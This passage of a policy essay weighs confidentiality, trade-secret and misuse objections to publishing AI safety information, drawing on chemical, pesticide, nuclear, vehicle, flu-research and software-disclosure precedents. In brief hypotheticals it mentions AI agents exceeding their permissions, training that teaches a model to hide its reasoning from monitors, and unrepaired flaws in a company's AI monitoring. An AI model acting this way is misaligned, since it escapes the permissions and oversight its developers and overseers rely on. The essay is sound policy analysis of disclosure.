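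### Do companies tell regulators more in confidence?

The main argument for confidentiality is that regulators would learn less without it. A company that expects its report to become public may describe the incident vaguely, ask lawyers to remove anything embarrassing, or avoid looking for problems. If so, the public might gain access only to less useful reports, and regulators would lose information they use to prevent accidents.

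A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). American nuclear plant operators had set up an institute that investigated safety problems and voluntarily gave its reports to the Commission, on condition that the Commission did not publish them without permission. A watchdog group requested the reports. The court held that an agency could keep voluntarily provided information secret if the provider would not normally release it to the public. It reasoned in part that the government might otherwise lose access to such information.

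This argument is serious for voluntary reports, because companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements, and AI companies sometimes do. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the 2024 tests whose results the two governments published. Those results were not especially damaging, so the companies' participation shows only that they will accept some publicity.

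The argument for confidentiality is weaker when companies must report. California and New York can fine a developer that hides an incident, whether or not the report is public. Confidentiality might still make the report more detailed, but it cannot guarantee that a company files one. Peloton had to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about dangerous defects immediately, and the confidentiality rules of section 6(b) covered its reports. By the time it reported the treadmill in March 2021, it knew of more than 150 incidents in which the machine had pulled in people, pets or objects. It later agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million. Confidentiality was not enough to make Peloton report on time, although publicity might have made it even slower, and one company's conduct cannot show how others would behave.

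The argument also applies only to information that comes from companies. An engineer might describe a model's failures less frankly if the public could read her report, but publishing the government's rules for reviewing that report gives her no reason to hold back. Most of what Protect Democracy asked for was the government's own information.

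## The trade secret objection

California and the European Union both require AI companies to publish some safety information, but let them leave out trade secrets or sensitive commercial information. How much the public learns therefore depends partly on what counts as a trade secret and who checks companies' claims.

### What counts as a trade secret

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that information is generally a trade secret in the United States if it has economic value because the public does not know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 adds that the value must come from keeping the information from people who could profit from it. A rival could profit from learning how a company trained its model, but it is harder to see how a rival could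 profit from learning the date of an accident.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

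Under the directive's preamble, information can have commercial value if a leak would probably harm the owner's financial interests or ability to compete. A company might argue that this covers an embarrassing test result, because customers could leave. But the preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a wish to hide a danger from the people exposed to it is unlikely to count as one.

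Neither law gives the owner a monopoly. A competitor may discover the same thing independently, or work it out by testing a product it has lawfully obtained. Outsiders can usually test a public model for dangerous abilities in the same way, unless they have agreed not to. They cannot test internal models, which the public knows least about, so secrecy protects the company most for those models.

Trade secret law also does not stop legislators from requiring disclosure. The European Union directive does not affect rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. The world trade treaty on intellectual property has a similar exception for test data on medicines and farm chemicals, which governments must protect from disclosure "except where necessary to protect the public", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*.

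Under a separate exception in the directive, courts must dismiss a claim against someone who revealed a trade secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided that the person acted to protect the general public interest. This would probably protect an employee who leaked proof that a company had hidden failed tests, but it might not protect one who leaked an honest assessment of a lawful but dangerous model, because nobody had done anything wrong. That employee would have to rely on another exception, for freedom of expression.

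American law protects fewer leaks. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It gives no immunity for disclosing one to a journalist.

### The argument and its weak points

A company that wants to keep its safety information secret could argue as follows:

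1. The information is valuable because competitors do not have it.
2. Publication destroys that value.
3. The loss discourages investment in research or gives rivals an unfair advantage.
4. This harm outweighs what the public gains.
5. So the company should be free to keep the information secret.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI relied on the first two premises when it sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires public summaries of training data. It said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That claim is plausible for a detailed list of datasets and how xAI uses them, but less so for a general summary. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

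The second premise is a good reason for caution, because a mistaken disclosure is permanent. A court can order a thief to stop using a stolen formula, but it cannot make a published formula secret again. Information withheld by mistake can usually be released later, though perhaps not before someone gets hurt.

Someone relying on the third premise can mistake a company's loss for a loss to everyone. If a rival learns a company's cheaper way to train models, that company loses an advantage, but customers may pay less. The public loses if companies expect so much copying that they stop doing the research. If every company has to disclose, each can also read its competitors' disclosures. The leading company would still give away more than it learns, and foreign companies outside the law could read everything without disclosing anything themselves.

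Whether the fourth premise is true depends on which safety information the company would have to publish, because the harm and the benefit both vary with it. Legislators regulating other industries have dealt with this by sorting information into categories.

### How other industries separate safety data from secrets

A company that withholds a chemical's exact identity under the 1986 right-to-know Act must give the chemical's general class instead. It must also show the EPA that:

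- it has kept the identity confidential;
- no other law requires it to disclose the identity;
- disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- competitors could not readily work out the identity by analysing the product.

Anyone can petition the EPA to review a trade secret claim, and the Act set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous claim. Doctors can obtain a chemical's identity to treat a patient, information the hospitals in Bhopal needed. Companies cannot claim trade secrecy when they report an emergency chemical release. Under California's AI law, by contrast, only the state's attorney general can sue a company over a bad redaction.

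The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which regulates industrial chemicals, goes further. Once a chemical is on the market or subject to the Act's testing or notification rules, companies generally cannot keep its health and safety studies confidential, including the underlying data. The EPA still protects details that would reveal how a company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

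Companies used the Act's protection for other information heavily. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. Congress tightened the rules in 2016. Companies must now substantiate most claims when they make them, and the EPA must review at least a quarter of claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

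Congress needed two attempts to draw a similar line for pesticides. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (Blackmun, 1984) recounts that a 1972 law protected "trade secrets" in the data companies submitted for pesticide approval. The law did not define the term, and companies persuaded judges that it could cover safety studies, so the EPA could not publish much of the evidence behind its approvals. In 1978 Congress opened health, safety and environmental data to the public, even if they were trade secrets. It continued to protect manufacturing processes unless the EPA found that people needed the information to avoid an unreasonable risk.

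Congress also protected companies' investment in safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its own. A rival could learn what a study found, but it could not freely use the study to get its own pesticide approved. For ten years after approval, competitors could not rely on a company's data about a new active ingredient to get their own products approved. For 15 years, they could rely on certain other data only if they offered to pay. The EPA also could not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent.

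This would work less well for AI training methods. Pesticide studies are valuable partly because a regulator requires them, and the regulator can refuse a copied one. But nobody could easily tell whether a company had used a rival's published training method inside its own data centre. Safety test results are more like the pesticide studies, because a company cannot show that its own model is safe by pointing to a rival's test.

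#### Glyphosate and clinical reports in Europe

The Aarhus Convention lets public authorities protect commercial confidentiality, but requires them to disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. The EU has applied a strong version of this rule to its own institutions since 2006. They cannot cite a company's commercial interests to withhold information that relates to emissions into the environment.

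The rule mattered in a dispute about glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Four members of the European Parliament asked the authority for the unpublished cancer studies it had used. It released the raw data but withheld the sections on experimental conditions, methods, results and discussion. In a separate case, it refused to give Anthony Tweedale two toxicity studies used to set glyphosate's safe daily intake.

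On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. The judges held that studies of glyphosate's effects related to emissions, because farmers deliberately release it into the environment. They reasoned that people need to understand what a release could do, as well as how much is released.

The glyphosate judgments gave the public access to the methods that companies used to test the product, which are very different from the methods they use to make it. An AI company can likewise describe how it tested a model for hacking ability without describing how it trained the model. Outsiders who disagree about the results cannot find out why they disagree unless they can see the testing methods.

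In January 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled against drug companies in two cases where they had tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing their reports. PTC Therapeutics wanted to protect a clinical study report on a muscular dystrophy drug, the same kind of document that the Tamiflu reviewers had spent years trying to get. MSD Animal Health and Intervet wanted to protect toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The companies argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential in their entirety.

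The judges held that the agency could use a general presumption of confidentiality but did not have to. An objecting company had to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and the risk had to be reasonably foreseeable. The agency had already agreed to remove a few details from PTC's report, such as batch numbers. Under the same rule, an AI company could still protect a sentence that revealed a training method, but it would have no ground for withholding the entire risk report.

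### Redacted crash reports

Companies have an incentive to label too much information a trade secret, because outsiders cannot read a redacted passage to check whether it contains one. Crash reports from makers of automated vehicles are a rare case where outsiders can check, because one company later released what it had withheld.

Federal rules require carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about eight months of robotaxi service in Austin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The crash descriptions were still redacted, so the public could not tell whether the software had failed or another driver had run into a robotaxi.

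Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent on 9 March, covered data on eight incidents. The company told the agency that releasing the data would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing how its software worked, what data its vehicles captured and how it investigated incidents. In May it withdrew its confidentiality claim over the robotaxi crash descriptions and filed new versions of the older reports, Electrek reported, which allowed the public to read about all 17 crashes. A remote human operator was driving in at least two of them. One operator sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

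Tesla's reversal does not prove that its original claim was false. A secret can lose its value over time, and the March submission may have contained technical data that the crash descriptions did not. But a rival could hardly copy Tesla's software from a crash description, such as one saying that a car hit a fence.

The comparison with other carmakers is more damaging. Electrek, which has often criticised Tesla's secrecy, found that the company redacted the description in 99.9% of its reports on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla also redacted the software version and whether the system was approved for that type of road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost no descriptions. Torque News reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the safety agency, told Congress in 2023 that redactions in public crash reports seemed to go beyond confidential business information.

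Tesla may have acted lawfully throughout. The commercial exemption in US records law depends largely on whether a company customarily keeps the information private, and Tesla said it did. A company can therefore meet that test by being consistently secretive, even about information of little use to a competitor.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Even if legislators decide that the public should see certain safety information, the US Constitution may prevent them from requiring companies to disclose it. Companies can argue that forced disclosure takes their property or compels them to speak.

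#### Taking property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property. Whether publishing the company's pesticide data would be a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted them:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could disclosure be a taking? |
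|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It made no promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | It guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | It warned companies that the EPA could disclose safety data | No |

Even for data from the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation. The Court reversed an order that had stopped the EPA from applying the law. It also said that Congress, not judges, should decide how much disclosure the public needs to be sure a product is safe.

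A disclosure law is therefore easier to defend if companies know about it before they train a model. California's training data law, AB 2013, applies to models released since January 2022, more than two years before the state enacted it. Sokhansanj says this could strengthen xAI's claim. California's SB 53, which covers risk assessments, lets companies redact trade secrets and so exposes the state to fewer such claims.

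But advance warning may not be enough. Monsanto received permission to sell a dangerous product in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce was not such a special benefit. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal each brand's ingredients, even though the law was meant to protect health. AI companies generally need no licence to sell a model, so they could argue that they resemble raisin growers more than pesticide makers. A law that required approval before release would weaken that argument.

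#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that judges review disclosure laws at three levels:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws survive.
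- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case, applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

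Because the level of scrutiny matters so much, a company's best strategy is often to argue that a required disclosure is an opinion. In 2022 California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued. Smith (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the company would probably win against those parts of the law because they forced companies to reveal their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

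California said the law was only a transparency measure. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He suggested that the state might have required the company to provide a sample of deleted posts without explaining why it had deleted them, though he did not say whether such a law would be constitutional.

AB 2013, the law at issue in xAI's case, requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether they include personal information. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own datasets too "generalized" and "abstract" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, in *Trade Secrets 2026*).

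Bernal also held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on free speech but had not shown that it was likely to win, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, asked the appeals court on 18 November to reverse his decision. The court had not published a ruling as of 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts said the outcome could affect many other disclosure laws.

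A requirement to publish safety information could be harder to defend than one to publish a training data summary. Bernal reasoned that customers could use the summaries to compare products, but much of the case for publishing risk assessments concerns people who are not customers. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the same appeals court blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children. The judges objected that companies would have to "opine" on harmful content. A company's estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe is also an opinion. The resemblance is limited, though, because a report on a model's ability to attack a power grid does not require the company to judge anyone else's speech.

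Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about AI products and how companies develop them, rather than judgments. A law that requires test results, testing conditions and dates of incidents would follow that advice. Outside scientists could form their own view of the evidence, as Cotra wants, even though the public would not get the company's reasoning.

### Secrets that would speed up other developers

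An AI company can also argue that secrecy protects the public. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that redactions to the METR study had removed information that was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers".

One version of the trade secret objection is that publishing a method that speeds up AI research would help more companies build dangerous models sooner, leaving governments and safety researchers less time to prepare. This argument could give people at risk their own reason to want the method kept secret, and it doesn't depend on profits or property rights. Publishing a pesticide study doesn't pose a similar problem, because a rival can't use it to quickly make a more dangerous pesticide.

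It is hard to say how long secrecy delays competitors. Companies hire one another's staff and often discover the same methods independently. Even a result published without its method can help competitors, because they learn which approach has worked. But AI companies often announce such results themselves. Anthropic reported its Mythos model's leap in hacking ability before releasing the model, which also let rivals know what was achievable. A company that publishes results when they impress customers has a weaker case for saying that similar results are too dangerous to publish when they might alarm the public.

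When a redaction protects both safety and profits, outsiders also can't tell which of the two the company made it for. The safety argument for secrecy is more convincing when the company would gain commercially by announcing what it withholds. Rivals that copied a good safety technique, such as a better way to monitor agents, would become safer, so the argument gives no reason to hide the technique unless it also makes models more capable.

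Disclosure could also slow development. Legislators are unlikely to limit the pace of AI research if they don't know how fast it is going. White called METR's findings "serious" and said that Anthropic's chief executive had called on companies to "pace the frontier" because the industry's progress was accelerating. That call is easier to assess if people outside the companies can see the evidence of acceleration. The safety argument is therefore a stronger reason to withhold methods than to withhold measurements.

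### Sorting five pieces of information

Suppose a company has five unpublished facts about its newest model:

| Fact | Usefulness to a rival | Relevance to danger |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed 7 of 10 simulated attacks on company networks | Low | High |
| The company's agents exceeded their permissions 31 times in three months | Very low | High |
| Training used 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations | Medium | Medium |
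| The full training recipe, including the data mixture and the order of steps | Very high | Usually low |
| AI agents did 60% of the company's research tasks this year | Medium to high | High |

The company should publish the attack result. It is a finding about what the product can do, like the result of a toxicity study. The company can describe the test conditions without including the attacks or explaining how it trained the model.

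The incident count is even easier to justify publishing. It might embarrass the company, but a rival could not build anything with it. Tesla's crash count was public while Tesla was still fighting to protect the details. A description of each incident could contain a real secret, such as the design of an unreleased tool, but the company could remove that detail and publish the rest.

Training compute is a more plausible secret. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a rival used 1.2 × 10²⁶ to build an equally capable one. If the company published its exact figure, the rival would learn that it could have cut its computing by five-sixths, and it would start looking for how. But the public also has an interest in the figure, because California's safety law has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The company could publish a range, such as "less than 10²⁶". This would show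 which side of the threshold the model was on, while the rival would learn only that it could have used at least a sixth less computing. AB 2013 already lets companies give the size of their datasets in general ranges.

The training recipe is the clearest trade secret, and publishing it would also speed up other developers. Most people could not use it to protect themselves or to judge the company's conduct, so the company should normally be able to withhold it. An exception might be a step that creates a specific danger, such as training that taught the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Pesticide law allows the EPA to reveal a manufacturing process when people need to know about it to avoid an unreasonable risk, and the same rule would make sense here. The company could disclose the dangerous step without the rest of the recipe.

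The share of research done by AI is the hardest to classify as either a trade secret or safety information. Rivals could learn from it how much work they could give to agents, and might then try to do so. It also measures risk, because a company whose agents do most of its research may advance faster than its staff can check the work. Chemical and pesticide laws can usually keep manufacturing processes secret because the public mainly needs to know what the product does. In AI research, the process itself may be dangerous even if the company never sells the model.

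The best compromise is for a company to publish how much of its research AI does, but not how it gets AI to do that work. METR has already published something close to this about Anthropic. It found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's role in research caused most of the acceleration. Rivals therefore already know that using AI for research can speed up progress. They would learn little more from a rounded percentage, but they could learn a great deal from the design of the company's agents and the instructions it gives them.

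Under this compromise, outsiders cannot easily check the percentage because they don't know how the company arrived at it. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The figure could also mislead, since 60% of the code, 60% of the tasks and 60% of the important ideas are very different amounts of research. The company should therefore publish what it counted and how uncertain the figure is. If it says even this would reveal a secret, it should have to show someone independent which passage would help a rival and how, as PTC had to do for its clinical report.

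## The misuse objection

Some safety information would be useless to a rival company but could help a criminal, so an AI company may have a reason to withhold it even when it isn't a trade secret.

### Four kinds of hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition is very broad, covering embarrassment, the loss of intellectual property, and even the risk to a criminal that the police might learn where he is. By that standard, a company could truthfully call a humiliating incident report an information hazard, because publishing it would harm the company.

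The misuse objection is about information that would help people to hurt others. It could do so in four ways:

- It could be a usable method. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- It could point to a weak spot. An attacker has countless options and saves effort by learning which is the most promising, even if the facts were already public.
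- It could signal that something is possible. The first atomic bomb showed every government that such a weapon would work, including those with no design for one.
- It could complete a picture. Several facts may be harmless separately but dangerous once somebody puts them together.

The objection then runs as follows:

1. Some safety information would help people who want to cause serious harm.
2. Once a company publishes it, the company cannot choose who reads it or take it back.
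3. The harm from helping attackers would be greater than the harm that defenders and overseers could prevent by using the information.
4. So the company should not publish it.

The first two premises are true of some safety information, so the argument depends on the third. To test it, we need to compare how much a disclosure adds to what a capable attacker already has with how much it adds for people trying to prevent harm. If anyone with an account can discover that a model writes convincing scam emails, a company gives scammers almost nothing by admitting it, while a legislator may learn a good deal. But a working method for bypassing a safeguard would be very useful to an attacker, and the legislator only needs to know that one exists.

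Less capable attackers matter too if a disclosure would let many of them do what only a few experts could do before.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

Disclosure rules for American chemical plants are the closest precedent. The 1986 right-to-know Act let people find out which chemicals a plant held, but not how far a cloud of gas might travel. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make facilities with large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals estimate this. Each had to analyse hypothetical accidents, including a worst case, and report the results in a risk management plan for governments and the public.

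The EPA planned to put facilities' risk management plans online, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (Department of Justice and EPA, 2000). It expected public attention to make more than 15,000 facilities safer. The FBI and intelligence officials objected that people anywhere in the world could then search anonymously for American targets. The EPA posted the plans without their accident scenarios, but anyone could still have requested the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act.

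Congress closed that route on 5 August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The Act exempted the scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act for at least a year. It also ordered the government to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of terrorism, and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. The government then had to write rules that minimised both accidental and deliberate chemical releases.

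The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk of an attack was "both real and credible". The department worried that a searchable database would offer "one-stop shopping" to a terrorist choosing between facilities, even though a skilled person could already calculate similar figures from public sources. It was also concerned that people could use the Internet anonymously.

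The EPA predicted that disclosure would significantly reduce the number and severity of accidents. Its evidence came largely from the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories that the press had named as the worst polluters had cut their releases more than others, though some may have been named after one unusually bad year.

Neither assessment estimated how many lives would be lost or saved, and the two agencies said they lacked the data to do so. One member of the public pointed out that accidents had caused many casualties, while no terrorist had successfully attacked an American chemical facility. The Department of Justice and EPA replied that police had recently foiled two plots, and that an attacker would try to cause far more damage than a typical accident does. They added that the danger from posting the scenarios would be immediate, while safety improvements would take time. That last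 point is not very persuasive, since the improvements can protect people for decades.

#### The reading rooms

The agencies settled on paper copies in reading rooms. The rules are still in force and appear in *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. A visitor who shows photo identification and signs in can see the scenarios for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country each calendar month. She can also see those for all facilities in the emergency planning district where she lives or works. She can take notes but cannot copy the pages by machine.

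Few people use the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports that the government set up 55 of them and counted 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, about one a month. The state and local agencies that the EPA contacted, which may run their own rooms, had recorded no visits. The EPA believes that a right-to-know website has made many visits unnecessary, but most rooms also require an appointment, and some are far from the plants. The rooms have done little to inform the public, and nobody knows whether they have deterred a terrorist.

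The rules also created an online service that seems better designed. People can type in an address and learn whether an accident might reach it. This gives families the warning they need without giving attackers a ranked list of targets. An AI company can't easily copy this service, because the harm from a dangerous model isn't confined to one area, and a warning to everyone at risk would also reach attackers.

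#### Later changes

Congress never restricted the rest of each plan, such as a facility's accident history, but access to it has changed repeatedly. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) recounts that in 2017 the agency required facilities to give hazard information to anyone who asked. In 2019 it dropped the requirement, saying it had given security too little weight. In 2024 it restored the requirement for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. The agency also opened an online database, the Public Data Tool, on 1 March 2024, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025).

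The EPA took the database offline in April 2025. A month earlier its head, Lee Zeldin, had said that the 2024 rule made plants "more vulnerable to attack", quoted in Truthout's *EPA Poised to Roll Back Rule*. Darya Minovi, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the database contained nothing sensitive. In February 2026 the EPA proposed restoring it without its map and with searches only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to answer requests themselves. According to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, the database was still offline in July.

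In its 2026 proposal, the EPA said it knew of no new data linking the disclosure of sensitive plan data to crime. It also cited research that found no terrorist attacks on North American process industries since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. This weakens the case for hiding the parts of the plans other than the scenarios. It doesn't prove that posting the scenarios would have been safe, because the government never tried it.

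Chernila and Pacenza (2026) object in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* that the EPA still relies on the Justice Department's 2000 assessment. They point to a March 2026 explosion at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, whose plan had gone offline with the database.

Although the database was taken down, the Society of Environmental Journalists directs reporters to a volunteer project that publishes a cleaned version with data through the end of 2025. The removal therefore keeps the information from residents who check only the EPA's website, but not from an attacker who is willing to search.

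### Nuclear documents after September 2001

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published many documents that might help someone plan an attack, especially in combination. In October 2001 it took its whole website offline and then restored material as staff reviewed it. In October 2004 it closed its online document library for another review.

That year it also began to withhold all its documents about two companies that made nuclear fuel for the Navy. In March 2006 about 35 litres of a solution containing highly enriched uranium leaked at one of them, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Nobody was hurt, but the liquid could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker. The public found out more than a year later, when the agency included the leak in a report to Congress. The agency then abandoned its blanket policy and began to release documents.

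The agency had good reason to hide details of naval fuel. But a short account of the leak would have been little use to an attacker, and people in Erwin needed it to judge whether the plant was safe. Because officials withheld everything about the two companies, they never had to ask how much each document would help an attacker.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how influenza might spread between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

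The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 an expert board that advises the US government recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board then reviewed revised versions and changed its advice in March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

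The board changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers made it clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board also heard more about how the results could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Its first recommendation was also impractical, because it depended on sending the missing details to scientists and officials who needed them, and no system for doing so existed.

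Redaction could have protected the method, but it was too late to hide that such a virus was possible. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the dispute made them famous. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire in this way, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. AI companies could avoid part of this problem by deciding, before they run a test, who will receive any dangerous findings.

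### Deadlines for software flaws

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' standard way to handle information that is dangerous now but will be much less dangerous later. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a fixed time. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles such reports, normally allows 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days and, if the maker fixes the flaw in time, usually waits another 30 so that people can install the update.

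A disclosure deadline matters because a maker that can keep a flaw secret has less reason to repair it quickly. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker will find the flaw independently. If the maker takes a year to repair it, the chance that an attacker finds it first is about 46%. If a deadline makes the maker finish in three months, the chance falls to about 14%. Publishing the details on the first day, however, would give them to every attacker before the repair was ready.

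There is evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire, but not how the flaw worked. An AI company could do the same for flaws in its safeguards.

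A software maker can often fix a flaw with a few lines of code, but an AI company may have to retrain its model, and competitors' models may have the same weakness. If people have already downloaded a model, the company cannot recall every copy. Deadlines for disclosing flaws in AI safeguards may therefore need to be longer than those for software, and a company should not have to publish a working method of bypassing the safeguards just because the deadline has passed.

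### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American AI companies, has proposed rules for sharing the results of biological safety tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information into three levels:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
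| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and results, and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

The tiers are precautionary, so information moves to a wider audience only if there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. A public report should still give the model's accuracy, compare it with human performance if people took part, and state the level of risk before and after safeguards. It should also include a sample question with hazardous details removed. Specific vulnerabilities may be shared more widely after the company has repaired them, or after a set time such as 12 months.

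Several items can move to a more secret tier if test results are bad. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts argue that a company that says its model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more than usual so that others can check. Both rules make sense as ways to limit misuse, since tests that find no dangerous ability give an attacker little to work with. But together they would give the public less evidence about models that seem dangerous than about models that seem safe.

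The rule about naming models has a similar problem. The Forum generally accepts naming a model that is already public, but it warns against drawing undue attention to models that readily produce harmful information and have poor safeguards. Naming such a model could help an attacker, but it could also help a university decide which model to buy.

The Forum would keep some training data private because it could be misused, but also because of "proprietary concerns". A company should have to justify each reason separately.

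### Four disclosures by an AI company

Publishing a company's overall score on a dangerous-capability test usually helps overseers much more than attackers. For example, if a model scores 80% on a set of biology questions and specialists average 45%, overseers learn that the model needs strong safeguards. Attackers learn that it knows a lot of biology, but they could discover that by using it. If the model is not public, they cannot try it, but they also cannot use it to cause harm unless they steal it. The company should be more careful with a breakdown by topic, which might show attackers where the model would be most useful for causing harm.

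An account of an unrepaired safeguard failure, such as the vulnerabilities that David Rein found in Anthropic's monitoring, is much more dangerous because it could show attackers both where a weakness is and how to exploit it. The public could still safely learn that the vulnerabilities existed, how serious they were and when the company expected to repair them. This would confirm to attackers that the vulnerabilities existed, but capable attackers already assume that safeguards have flaws. After the repair, the company could describe in general terms what went wrong. If it missed its repair date, it should have to say so publicly and give a regulator the full account.

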